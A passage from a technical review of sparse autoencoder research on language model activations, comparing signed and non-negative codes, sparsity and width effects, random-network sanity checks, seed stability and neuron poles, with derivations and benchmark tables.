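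## Sparse autoencoders retrained with signed codes

The semi-NMF experiments left out signed coefficients, but SAE researchers have tested them. Since 2025, several groups have trained SAEs whose latents can be positive or negative, and two compared them in detail with non-negative SAEs. The signed SAEs often reconstruct activations better with the same number of latents, but it is much less clear that they are easier to interpret.

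### Where the ReLU comes from

The ReLU in an SAE's encoder can look like a technical convenience that happens to keep the code non-negative. Zhu and colleagues show that it follows from a choice of penalty. They start from sparse coding, which looks for the code that minimizes

$$\tfrac12\|x-(Dz+b)\|_2^2+\lambda R(z),$$

where $R$ is a penalty that favors sparse codes. The proximal gradient method solves this by repeating two steps. It moves the code a little in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error, which gives some vector $u$. Then it replaces $u$ with

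$$\mathrm{prox}_{\lambda R}(u)=\arg\min_v\ \tfrac12\|v-u\|_2^2+\lambda R(v),$$

the vector that best balances closeness to $u$ against a low penalty. Starting from $z=0$ with a step size of 1, the first round gives

$$z=\mathrm{prox}_{\lambda R}\big(D^\top(x-b)\big).$$

An SAE's encoder has the same form, but it learns its own matrix and offset instead of copying them from the decoder. This partly makes up for stopping after one round.

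The penalty $R$ determines the activation function. If $R$ is the sum of the coefficients and negative coefficients are forbidden, each coefficient $v$ minimizes $\frac12(v-u)^2+\lambda v$ over $v\ge 0$. The slope is zero at $v=u-\lambda$, so the minimizer is $\max(u-\lambda,0)$, which is a ReLU with a cutoff at $\lambda$. If $R$ instead counts the active coefficients, the objective is $\lambda$ when $v=u$ and $u^2/2$ when $v=0$. Keeping $u$ is therefore better when $u$ is above $\sqrt{2\lambda}$, which gives JumpReLU. Allowing at most $k$ active coefficients gives TopK.

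In all three cases, the ban on negative numbers is a separate part of the penalty, and removing it gives a signed counterpart:

| Sparsity term | With the ban | Without the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | ReLU: subtract $\lambda$, stop at zero | Move $u$ toward zero by $\lambda$, stop at zero |
| Number of active coefficients | JumpReLU: keep $u$ if $u\ge\sqrt{2\lambda}$ | Keep $u$ if $\lvert u\rvert\ge\sqrt{2\lambda}$ |
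| At most $k$ active | TopK: keep the $k$ largest values | AbsTopK: keep the $k$ largest absolute values |

With $\lambda=0.5$, for example, ReLU turns 1.2 into 0.7, while JumpReLU leaves it at 1.2. Both turn −1.2 into zero, but their signed counterparts give −0.7 and −1.2, respectively.

Zhu and colleagues chose the last row for their experiments. Take the vector (0.9, −1.4, 0.3, −0.2, 0.6) with $k=2$. TopK keeps the two largest values and gives (0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0.6). AbsTopK keeps the two values largest in magnitude and gives (0.9, −1.4, 0, 0, 0). If the atoms are perpendicular and have unit length, the squared error is 2.09 for TopK and 0.49 for AbsTopK, because TopK drops the −1.4.

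The usual definition of TopK also applies a ReLU to the values it keeps, but this has almost no effect. The ReLU matters only when fewer than $k$ values are positive, and in the SAEs of Zhu and colleagues $k$ was about 1/160 of the number of latents. They point out that Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had found the training curves with and without the ReLU indistinguishable. Removing the ReLU from TopK therefore doesn't produce a signed code, because TopK ranks the latents by value instead of by absolute value, which usually excludes negative values before the ReLU is applied.

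With sign splitting, an AbsTopK SAE is in effect a TopK SAE with twice as many latents, arranged in opposite pairs that share their weights. If each of the five latents in the example had a partner with the opposite atom, TopK would choose from ten values. The two largest would be 1.4 and 0.9, and the reconstruction would be the same as with AbsTopK. At equal width, AbsTopK therefore has the same number of parameters as TopK but twice as many directions to choose from.

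### The argument about two-ended concepts

Zhu and colleagues think this is the right way to use the parameters because many concepts have two opposite ends. In word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen", which suggests that gender is a direction and that the sign along it distinguishes male from female. A non-negative SAE fragments such a direction and may lose one end of it altogether. As an illustration, they wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", and showed an AbsTopK latent that was positive for one and negative for the other. This single chosen example shows that such latents exist, but not how common they are.

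SAEs do sometimes lose one end, at least in toy models. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes SAEs trained on a small model whose true features are known.

In one case from this 2026 paper, an SAE with TopK followed by a ReLU learned a single atom for two opposite features. Ignoring sign, the atom was almost perfectly aligned with both (its absolute cosine with one of them was 0.9998), but it activated every time the feature it pointed toward was present and never for the other. Two SAEs contained five such pairs in total, and these accounted for every feature that seemed to have been recovered but had no causal effect.

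In language models, two latents seem to be the more common outcome. Dorrell notes that the opposite pairs Sun and colleagues found among dense latents disappeared with AbsTopK. The non-negativity constraint therefore causes this kind of fragmentation. The harm is limited, since in Dorrell's result, data along a single line never require more than two latents, even if a cluster of extreme values seems to warrant its own.

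Examples from Sun and colleagues suggest that merging a pair would help a reader in some cases but not others, depending on what its two ends mean. In Gemma 2 2B, the combined activation of one pair closely tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token, so a single latent running from confident to uncertain would describe it well. Other pairs have no fixed meaning. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

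Sun and colleagues tested such pairs by steering the model toward each latent and asking a language model which latent's examples the new text resembled. The judgment was uncertain in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same context, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other contexts. These pairs vary along a line, and steering toward either end changes the model's output, but a signed latent would be no easier to name than the two non-negative ones.

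### What AbsTopK improved

Zhu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained TopK, JumpReLU and AbsTopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Each SAE had 16 times as many latents as activation dimensions. TopK and AbsTopK differ only in their selection rule, so comparing them is a nearly ideal way to test non-negativity.

AbsTopK had a lower reconstruction error at most levels of sparsity, and its reconstructions usually did less damage to the model's predictions. This improvement is useful, but it is little evidence that the model contains two-ended concepts, because AbsTopK can use any code that TopK can and so, with perfect training, could never do worse.

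The other tests came from SAEBench, a collection of benchmarks for SAEs, and two of them involve switching latents off. In spurious correlation removal, a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. Researchers then switch off selected latents, such as those for gender, and measure how far this closes the gap between the classifier and an unbiased one. In targeted probe perturbation, they switch off the latents for one category and check whether only the classifier for that category gets worse.

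RAVEL tests whether researchers can change one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others. The unlearning test measures how well they can remove hazardous biology knowledge, and sparse probing measures how well they can classify texts from a few latents. The table shows averages over two layers of each model, and higher scores are always better.

| Test | TopK | JumpReLU | AbsTopK | Layers where AbsTopK was best |
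|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 8 of 8 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 8 of 8 |
| Unlearning | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 6 of 8 |
| Avoiding feature absorption | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 6 of 8, one tie |
| RAVEL | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 6 of 8 |
| Sparse probing | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 6 of 8 |

AbsTopK was clearly ahead only on the two tests that switch latents off to change a classifier. Part of that lead may arise because each signed latent covers two opposite directions. Switching one off removes both, so if every method switches off the same number of latents, AbsTopK can remove up to twice as many directions. A fairer comparison would use a TopK SAE with twice the width and switch off twice as many of its latents.

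None of these tests measures whether anyone can describe the latents. SAEBench includes an automated interpretability score, but Zhu and colleagues left it out because other researchers had questioned its reliability. Their conclusion that signed codes improve interpretability therefore rests on task performance and on examples like the one about men and women.

They also steered Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B to refuse harmful requests, and checked how much general knowledge the models lost. Every method raised scores on HarmBench, a safety test, from 17 or 19 to between 69 and 81. AbsTopK beat the better of the other two SAEs by 0.4 to 2.2 points. Steering with TopK lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by 2.1 to 3.7 points, while AbsTopK lowered them by only 0.9 to 1.4. This made AbsTopK about as good as difference-in-means.

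The smaller loss on MMLU is the more convincing result because it appeared in all four layers tested. But steering in two directions doesn't require a signed code. Zhu and colleagues describe suppressing a concept in ordinary SAEs by setting its latent to a negative value.

### A gated autoencoder with two signs

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) removes the non-negativity constraint from a different design, the Gated SAE. An L1 penalty makes an SAE underestimate its coefficients, as when 1.2 became 0.7 in the example above. A Gated SAE avoids this by computing whether a latent is active separately from how large it should be, and applying the penalty only to the first computation.

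The signed version measures how far the data extend along a latent's atom, $t=d^\top(x-b)$, and computes a gate value $\pi=\alpha t+\beta$. In its simplest form, the coefficient is

$$a=\begin{cases}\mathrm{ReLU}(gt+m) & \text{if }\pi>\theta\\ 0 & \text{if }-\theta\le\pi\le\theta\\ -\mathrm{ReLU}(-gt+m) & \text{if }\pi<-\theta.\end{cases}$$

Each latent has its own learned $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\theta$, $g$ and $m$. With $\alpha=g=1$, $\beta=m=0$ and $\theta=0.5$, values of 0.8 and −0.8 stay the same, and 0.3 becomes zero. The threshold determines which latents are active but doesn't shrink their values. Wieciech and colleagues first gave the two signs separate thresholds and gains, then found that shared ones worked just as well.

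They tested the design on synthetic data made from 128 directions, each of which could be positive or negative. A non-negative Gated SAE with 128 latents had a mean squared error of 0.0130. Doubling its width reduced the error to 0.00996, and the signed version reached the same error with 128 latents. For data like these, a signed code needs half as many latents, as sign splitting would predict.

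In another toy experiment, Wieciech and colleagues placed pairs of opposite features in a plane and tested whether the signed SAE would use one latent for each pair. It did when only one pair was active at a time. When two or more pairs were active, fewer than 5% of the pairs had a single latent that correctly tracked both features, although the latents still carried some information about the signs.

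Overlap makes this hard because one unit along each of two perpendicular axes gives the same sum as 1.41 units along the diagonal, where the SAE may also have an atom. A plane with 16 pairs is an extreme case, and activations with 2,048 dimensions leave far more room. But dozens of latents are active on each token in a real SAE, so the result with one active pair isn't good evidence about language models, and Wieciech and colleagues don't claim that it carries over.

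### Comparisons at 64 active latents

For the main experiment, they trained SAEs on the MLP output, attention output and residual stream of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. The residual stream is the running vector that successive layers add to. The table compares a signed SAE with 16,384 latents to Gated SAEs of the same width and twice the width, all with an average of 64 active latents. $R^2$ is the share of the variance that the reconstruction explains, and dead latents almost never activate.

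| Activations | $R^2$ vs same width | Dead latents vs same width | $R^2$ vs double width | Dead latents vs double width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, MLP | +0.017 | −48 points | +0.016 | −74 points |
| Pythia, attention | −0.008 | −26 points | −0.008 | −35 points |
| Pythia, residual stream | 0.000 | −2 points | +0.001 | −54 points |
| SmolLM3, MLP | +0.013 | −52 points | +0.022 | −82 points |
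| SmolLM3, attention | −0.006 | −57 points | −0.007 | −62 points |
| SmolLM3, residual stream | −0.002 | +10 points | −0.001 | −41 points |

The signed SAE reconstructed MLP outputs better, attention outputs slightly worse, and the residual stream about equally well. It matched an SAE of twice its width, but many of the wider SAE's latents were dead. On Pythia's MLP output, about 74% were dead, which left roughly 8,600 working latents, almost the same number as in the Gated SAE with half the width. Nearly all of the signed SAE's 16,384 latents worked, so it had about twice as many working latents as either.

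The benefit on MLP outputs may therefore come more from keeping latents alive than from representing two-ended concepts. A latent that can be positive or negative has two ways to be useful, which probably makes it less likely to die during training. If better training could revive the dead latents in a non-negative SAE, much of the advantage might disappear.

Other training details had effects of a similar size. With 32,768 latents on Pythia's MLP output, $R^2$ was 0.741 for the signed SAE and 0.711 for the Gated SAE. When the signed SAE's thresholds started at 0.001 instead of 0.1, its $R^2$ fell to 0.715 and 27% of its latents died. On SmolLM3's MLP output, however, the signed SAE did well with a starting value of 0.001. On SmolLM3's residual stream, the wider signed SAE often failed badly unless training also reset the thresholds of dead latents.

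Wieciech and colleagues found that AbsTopK did worse than the non-negative Gated SAE on Pythia's MLP output, with an $R^2$ of 0.666, even though none of its latents were dead. This doesn't directly contradict Zhu and colleagues, who compared AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on the residual stream. Wieciech and colleagues didn't train an ordinary TopK SAE, so their result doesn't show what AbsTopK gains from using signed codes.

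The designs also differ in ways unrelated to sign. AbsTopK uses exactly 64 latents on every token, while the number can vary by token in a Gated SAE. AbsTopK also learns a separate encoder matrix, whereas the gated versions reuse the decoder's atoms. A hybrid that picked 64 latents by absolute value but took its coefficients from the gated design reached 0.724, most of the way from AbsTopK's score to that of the signed gated version. All three have signed codes. Design can evidently matter more for reconstruction than whether the code is signed.

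### A blinded test of the two sides

Wieciech and colleagues motivated their method with contrasts such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low", and later tested whether real latents encode such contrasts. They sampled 150 latents that used both signs, 25 from each set of activations, and collected 12 passages for each side of each latent. Two language models, which were not told which method a latent came from, described each side and then classified the two sides as opposites, related in some other way or unrelated.

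| Pairs of passage sets | Unrelated |
|---|---|
| Two sides of a signed gated latent | 64% |
| Two sides of an AbsTopK latent | 59% |
| Two nearly opposite latents in a Gated SAE | 63% |
| Sides of two different latents, paired at random | 65% |

The judges agreed on a clear opposition for only 2 of 135 signed gated latents (1.5%) and none of the random pairs. The difference isn't statistically significant. One of the two latents had concrete, countable nouns on one side and abstract plurals on the other.

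The judges agreed only moderately and may have missed some subtle oppositions. When both sets of passages came from the same side of a latent, they recognized a relation only 75% of the time. However, they identified all four of the clear opposites included as a check. Even if they missed half of the real oppositions, the true rate would be around 3%.

The result also fits the training objective. Suppose two features never occur together and have directions with cosine $c\le 0$. If they must share one atom, the best atom loses an average fraction $(1+c)/2$ of their squared length. The loss is zero for exact opposites and half for perpendicular features. Training therefore tends to pair features that point in opposite directions, regardless of what they mean. It may also pair poorly matched features when atoms are scarce.

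AbsTopK seems especially prone to this. On MLP outputs and the residual stream, nearly all of its latents used both signs. In the narrower signed gated SAEs, the share ranged from 8% to 77%, depending on the activations. If latents used both signs mainly to represent two-ended concepts, we would not expect nearly every latent in a dictionary to do so.

### Opposite effects without opposite meanings

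A second experiment seems to favor signed codes. Wieciech and colleagues moved one latent's coefficient at a time between its usual negative and positive extremes and recorded how the model's next-token probabilities changed. They scored each latent by the negated correlation between the changes at the two extremes, so a score of 1 means exactly opposite effects.

The signed gated latents averaged 0.83, and AbsTopK latents scored between 0.83 and 0.99. Random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because pushing either way disturbed the model similarly. Nearly opposite latents from a Gated SAE scored between −0.38 and −0.71. Wieciech and colleagues conclude that, unlike a pair of non-negative latents, a signed latent works like a dial.

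This is good evidence that the model's output responds consistently to the learned directions. It is weaker evidence that opposite directions represent opposite concepts. If one direction makes words about casinos more likely, its reverse can make them less likely without representing an opposite of casinos. The passages that activate the negative side may be about an unrelated subject.

Two exactly opposite atoms allow the same changes to the activations as one signed atom, so they should get the same score. The pairs' low scores suggest that those in the Gated SAE weren't close enough to opposite. They don't show that splitting a genuine two-ended direction into two latents would stop it from working as a dial.

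### What this means for a reader

If the positive and negative sides of a latent are usually unrelated, a single description of the latent will usually be wrong. A reader has to look at each side separately, so a signed dictionary with 16,384 latents can require up to 32,768 descriptions. The signed code saves parameters but doesn't reduce how much a person has to read, and a non-negative code separates the sides automatically.

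When the two ends of a signed latent belong together, researchers can recover the connection in a non-negative code by searching for opposite atoms, as Sun and colleagues did. They can just as easily split a signed latent after training and describe each side separately. For a reader who does neither, the audit suggests that non-negative latents are the safer default, since missing an occasional opposition is less harmful than routinely treating unrelated features as one concept.

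Sharing an atom could also blur both features. If their directions are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of −0.6, the best shared atom is about (0.89, −0.45), which misses 20% of each feature's squared length. Two non-negative latents could match both directions exactly. This loss may make each side of a signed latent respond less cleanly to its feature, though nobody has measured the effect on readability.

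The audit gives only limited evidence of how interpretable each side is on its own. Both judges found both sides at least partly interpretable in 36% of the signed gated latents. If the two sides were independent and equally likely to be interpretable, each would be interpretable about 60% of the time, but there is no matching figure for ordinary non-negative latents.

The most informative comparison would be between an AbsTopK SAE and a TopK SAE with twice as many latents. Both can use the same number of directions, and they differ only in whether opposite directions must share a latent. Researchers could check that both SAEs have similar numbers of working latents, then describe each direction separately and test how well the descriptions predict new activations. Wieciech and colleagues trained gated SAEs at the right widths for a version of this test, but compared them mainly on reconstruction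 and dead latents.

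## Sparse autoencoders with sparsity, width or training varied

Most SAE experiments keep the code non-negative and vary something else. They can show whether a non-negative code stays readable with less sparsity, a narrower dictionary or little training, but not what a signed code would do.

### The first comparison with PCA and ICA

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, with a ReLU, an L1 penalty and twice as many latents as dimensions. GPT-4 described each feature from texts that activated it, and a language model then used the description to predict the feature's activations on other texts. Each feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Scores varied a lot between features, and the first five in one layer scored 0.33, −0.11,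 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

On average across 150 features per method, the SAE did far better in the early layers than PCA, ICA, random directions or the individual coordinates of the residual stream. By layer 4 ICA was about as good, and in the final layer the SAE had little advantage over any of them.

| Method | Sign of code | Sparsity penalty? | Overcomplete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Non-negative | Yes | Yes, twice as wide |
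| PCA | Either | No | No |
| ICA | Either | No | No |
| Random directions | Non-negative (negatives set to zero) | No | Not applicable |
| Single coordinates | Non-negative (negatives set to zero) | No | No |

The SAE differs from PCA and ICA in all three properties, so its higher scores can't be attributed to any single one. The last two rows provide more evidence about sign, because Cunningham and colleagues replaced their negative values with zeros. The resulting non-negative codes still scored well below the SAE in early layers, so applying a ReLU to an arbitrary direction is not enough to make it interpretable.

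They mention no such step for PCA and ICA, so the negative ends of the PCA and ICA components may have lowered their scores, as in some of the image and word-vector tests. ICA also learned from a smaller sample, about 4 million activations.

ICA did better in the later *ICA Lens* (2026), which found it highly competitive with SAEs at sparse probing and consistently ahead of PCA. Its audits also found readable components in several places in the models. ICA looks for directions whose coefficients are far from normally distributed, which often means they are near zero most of the time and occasionally large. The resulting code is therefore often roughly sparse, but its coefficients can be negative and the dictionary has no extra atoms. ICA components often respond to a whole set of related tokens, while SAE latents more often respond to isolated ones.

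### A ReLU without a sparsity penalty

In theory, training a ReLU autoencoder with no penalty does not favor interpretable directions. With sign splitting, any full set of perpendicular directions reconstructs the input perfectly, so training needs something like an L1 penalty to favor some directions over others.

Cunningham and colleagues trained a dictionary without the sparsity penalty and used it in a causal test on Pythia-410M. The task was to predict the recipient's name in sentences where one person gives something to another. They changed the recipient's name, recorded the new coefficients, and copied them into the run on the original sentence for more and more features, until the predictions came close to those for the changed sentence. Sparse dictionaries needed fewer features and smaller edits than PCA. The dictionary trained without the penalty did not have this advantage, although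 its coefficients were still non-negative.

This is one of the few experiments that remove the sparsity pressure but keep the sign constraint, and it suggests that most of the effect comes from sparsity. However, it covers only one task and measures how few features control the answer, not whether people can interpret them.

### More latents, more active latents

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. They separately varied width (the total number of latents) and sparsity (the number $k$ active on each token). The code was in effect non-negative throughout.

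One of their measures is close to readability. For each latent, an algorithm takes texts that activate it, cuts each text to the shortest ending that still activates the latent, and replaces unnecessary tokens with wildcards. The resulting patterns serve as the explanation. Its precision is the share of predicted activations that occur, and its recall is the share of real activations that it predicts. For example, if a latent responds only to "don't stop" and "can't stop", an explanation that covers every "stop" has perfect recall but poor precision.

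The second measure checks for 61 known concepts, such as sentiment, by finding the single latent that best predicts each. The third switches off one latent at a time and measures how concentrated the effect on the output is.

| Measure | More latents | More active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Token-pattern explanations | Better | Worse |
| Best latent for a known concept | Better | Better |
| Concentrated effect on output | Better | Better |

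The trends for active latents no longer held at $k=512$, close to the number of dimensions. With 2,048 latents, a quarter are active on an average token. Many are active so often that their activations are trivial to predict, so the explanations score well but are not very informative.

Greater sparsity therefore improves only one of the three measures, although that one is the closest to what a reader does. The concept test also favors wide dictionaries, because it keeps only the best latent and a larger set is more likely to contain a good match by chance. The test also uses each latent's value before TopK is applied, so it tests a direction rather than a sparse, non-negative code.

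Training choices affected how well latents could be explained, even when sign, width and sparsity stayed about the same. Explanations for TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of those for ReLU latents, with only slightly lower precision. Gao and colleagues also trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and reported that many of the weaker, randomly sampled activations didn't fit a single meaning.

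*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives a clearer estimate of the effect of sparsity through a comparison inside transformers, testing networks whose own neurons pass through TopK. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 neurons, then used the description to sort 20 new examples by whether they activated the neuron.

| Relative width | TopK? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 56.5% |
| 4 | No | 60.5% |
| 32 | No | 66.7% |
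| 32 | Yes | 86.6% |

Guessing would score 50%. The widest dense network scored 10 points higher than the narrowest, and adding sparsity at the same width raised the score by another 20. If the dense neurons could be negative, TopK would also have removed most of the negative values, so some of the 20 points might come from removing those values rather than from sparsity. The neurons were part of the network during training, so an SAE added to a finished model might behave differently.

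SAE width seems to have little effect on how readable the average latent is. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) normally used dictionaries 64 times as wide as the activations, with 32 active latents. On Pythia-1B they also tried SAEs only twice as wide as the activations, with 4 active latents. Reconstruction got clearly worse, but the interpretability scores stayed similar. On Pythia-160M, varying the width from 16 to 128 times that of the activations made little difference either.

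A wide dictionary may therefore mainly help an SAE cover more concepts, since a small one can have readable latents and still miss most of what the network represents. But even these small SAEs were overcomplete, so a dictionary no wider than the activations would be a better test. The nearest cases are ICA and the 100-latent SAEs that Shafran and colleagues trained on 200 sentences as a baseline for semi-NMF. Those SAEs did poorly, but they probably had too little data.

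### How small a difference the scores can detect

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the automated interpretability score in *SAEBench* (2025). A language model writes a description of a latent, then predicts which new sequences activate it. The score is the share of its predictions that are correct.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran this test five times on one Gemma-2-2B SAE with about 65,000 latents and got an average score of 0.839. Chanin estimates that the scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. The test is therefore precise enough to detect the gaps in *Sparse Transformer*, but not the small differences that often separate SAE designs.

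Chanin also trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries of several sizes, and used three random seeds for each. Only seven of 34 metrics distinguished the versions with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. Automated interpretability was not one of the seven.

Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation had a worse problem. When these tests switched off 500 latents, scores fell as SAEs trained, as if training made an SAE worse. Spurious correlation removal scores sometimes fell with only 10 latents switched off. Chanin recommends not using either test to evaluate SAEs. AbsTopK had its clearest lead over non-negative SAEs on these two tests, so that lead is weaker evidence for signed codes than it appeared.

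### SAEs trained on random networks

A stricter check is to apply an SAE to a model that should contain nothing learned. Heap and colleagues used the same SAE design, text and scoring to compare SAEs on trained Pythia models with SAEs on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described 100 latents per SAE, then judged whether marks on tokens in new texts correctly showed where each latent was active.

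In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. In the smallest, the trained network did better.

Heap and colleagues also ran a control that kept the network's trained weights but replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. Scores fell almost to chance, even though the SAE still had a sparse, non-negative code and a dictionary 64 times as wide as the activations. These three properties therefore can't create readable latents by themselves. The control is a weak test, though, because no description of the text could predict activations that are unrelated to it.

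A random network is different because it still gives the same token the same starting vector. Suppose a sparse code $z$ generates the network's inputs as $x=Dz$. A random weight matrix $W$ turns them into

$$Wx=(WD)z,$$

which has new atoms but exactly the same code. An SAE can then recover structure that was already in the text. Heap and colleagues show that this can happen in toy models, and that random networks may even make their inputs look sparser, but they leave open which effect explains the results for transformers.

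In random networks, most latents responded to one token or a few, such as "trainers" or "papers". In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these, such as one for economic development and business, still had accurate descriptions. An average score does not reflect this difference, because single-word latents are about the easiest kind to describe.

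Even then, the language model's description of a latent can be wrong. One latent in a random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the language model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

Replies in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, mostly blamed the scoring. One commenter argued that single-token latents explain the similar scores, and another expected the latents from random networks to be much worse on inspection. The thread also quotes a control with random weights from Anthropic's 2023 work on a one-layer model, which produced many single-token features and others that the researchers couldn't make much sense of. Heap and colleagues largely agree with this reading and say their result doesn't mean SAEs on trained models fail to find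 meaningful features.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted what the SAE could learn. Their SAEs had 73,728 latents for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, with an average of 160 latents active. The table shows results for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number for each token. Probing uses only the best single latent for each concept, and the RAVEL test measures causal editing.

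| Restriction | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Atoms stay close to random starting directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Atoms fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents per SAE and classified 100 sequences per latent as active or inactive. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and the one whose atoms had to stay close to random directions scored 0.88. The restricted SAEs had latents for deadlines, measurements and words about kindness.

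Across the models and layers tested by Korznikov and colleagues, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Their description of the baselines as matching trained SAEs is therefore a little too strong. But many of the gaps are small, and a researcher who saw only a restricted SAE's score could easily mistake that SAE for a good one.

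Most of the restricted SAEs could still learn a lot, so the results don't show that any sparse, non-negative code looks readable whatever its directions. Restricting or fixing the atoms leaves the encoder free to learn which texts activate each latent, and the interpretability score depends only on those texts.

The atoms that stayed "close" to random could also change considerably. They had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting direction, which allows a perpendicular component of length $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$. An atom could therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

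Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any random starting direction, but an atom can be useful without matching a feature that closely. Raising the minimum cosine between each atom and its starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Even at 0.95, an atom can have a cosine of about 0.3 with a real feature.

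Fixing the encoder is the better test because it makes each latent a random direction with a learned threshold. Only about 30% of these latents scored above 0.7, so most random directions don't produce a readable latent. Still, 30% is a lot for untrained directions. The share is probably this high because vectors for the same or similar tokens lie close together, so the few tokens that pass a high threshold often have something in common.

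That explanation depends on sparsity, since a lower threshold would admit more unrelated tokens. Korznikov and colleagues didn't vary sparsity and sign in this interpretability test, but doing so with a random encoder would take little compute. Researchers could keep the same directions, change the threshold, and compare the positive end of each direction with both ends together.

Interpretability scores can be too lenient toward untrained SAEs, but better scores are possible. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs on labeled images with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. The untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on CKNNA, an existing metric, but both it and the random activations scored nearly zero on another metric, TAPAScore.

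In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues created artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once and no negative coefficients. They gave four SAE designs the correct width and sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK closely recovered only 3, although it explained about two thirds of the variance.

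Both designs had the same width, the same average sparsity and a non-negative code, so these properties don't determine which features an SAE finds. When some features were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the common ones. TopK's advantage may be specific to artificial data, since on Gemma its restricted versions were again competitive with the trained one.

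### Different seeds, different readable features

Random starting weights also affect fully trained SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in the random seed. They matched the latents in each pair and counted a feature as shared if both the encoder directions and the atoms had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, while two with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3.1 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, on average about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

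Latents that appeared with more seeds had better descriptions on average, but many unmatched latents were readable too. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was right 86.5% of the time. The closest latent in the other SAE had an almost unrelated direction. So a dictionary with readable latents need not be the only possible one, and a second training run may not find the same latents. This is unsurprising, since the identifiability theorems don't cover overcomplete dictionaries.

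The overlap between seeds decreased with more latents and with more active latents, and increased with longer training. ReLU and Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. All of these SAEs have non-negative codes, so the sign constraint doesn't explain why some are more stable.

The unmatched latents still have some structure. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. The individual unstable directions change from seed to seed, but together they lie in lower-dimensional subspaces that reappear. Within such a subspace, training seems to settle on somewhat arbitrary axes, much as PCA and ordinary word vectors can. A sparse,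 non-negative code only partly restricts the choice of axes in these parts of the dictionary.

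## Observation of single neurons with each sign read separately

Neurons don't change with the random seed of an SAE, because they are parts of the language model itself. They also supply a non-negative code without any further training. Sign splitting turns each neuron's activation $a_i$ into two non-negative numbers, and the output of the MLP block stays exactly the same:

$$\sum_i a_iv_i=\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(a_i)\,v_i+\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(-a_i)\,(-v_i).$$

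Each term on the right describes one neuron pole, which is one sign of a neuron's activation treated as a separate unit. A model has at most twice as many poles as neurons. For example, each MLP layer in Qwen3-4B has 9,728 neurons, and so up to 19,456 poles. Each token's vector has 2,560 dimensions, so there are up to 7.6 poles per dimension.

The poles therefore have two of the three properties of an SAE, a non-negative code and an overcomplete dictionary, but they lack the third, sparsity. If no activation is exactly zero, half of the poles are active on every token, so a researcher who wants a short list of active poles has to ignore the weak ones.

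### Why a gated neuron has two signs

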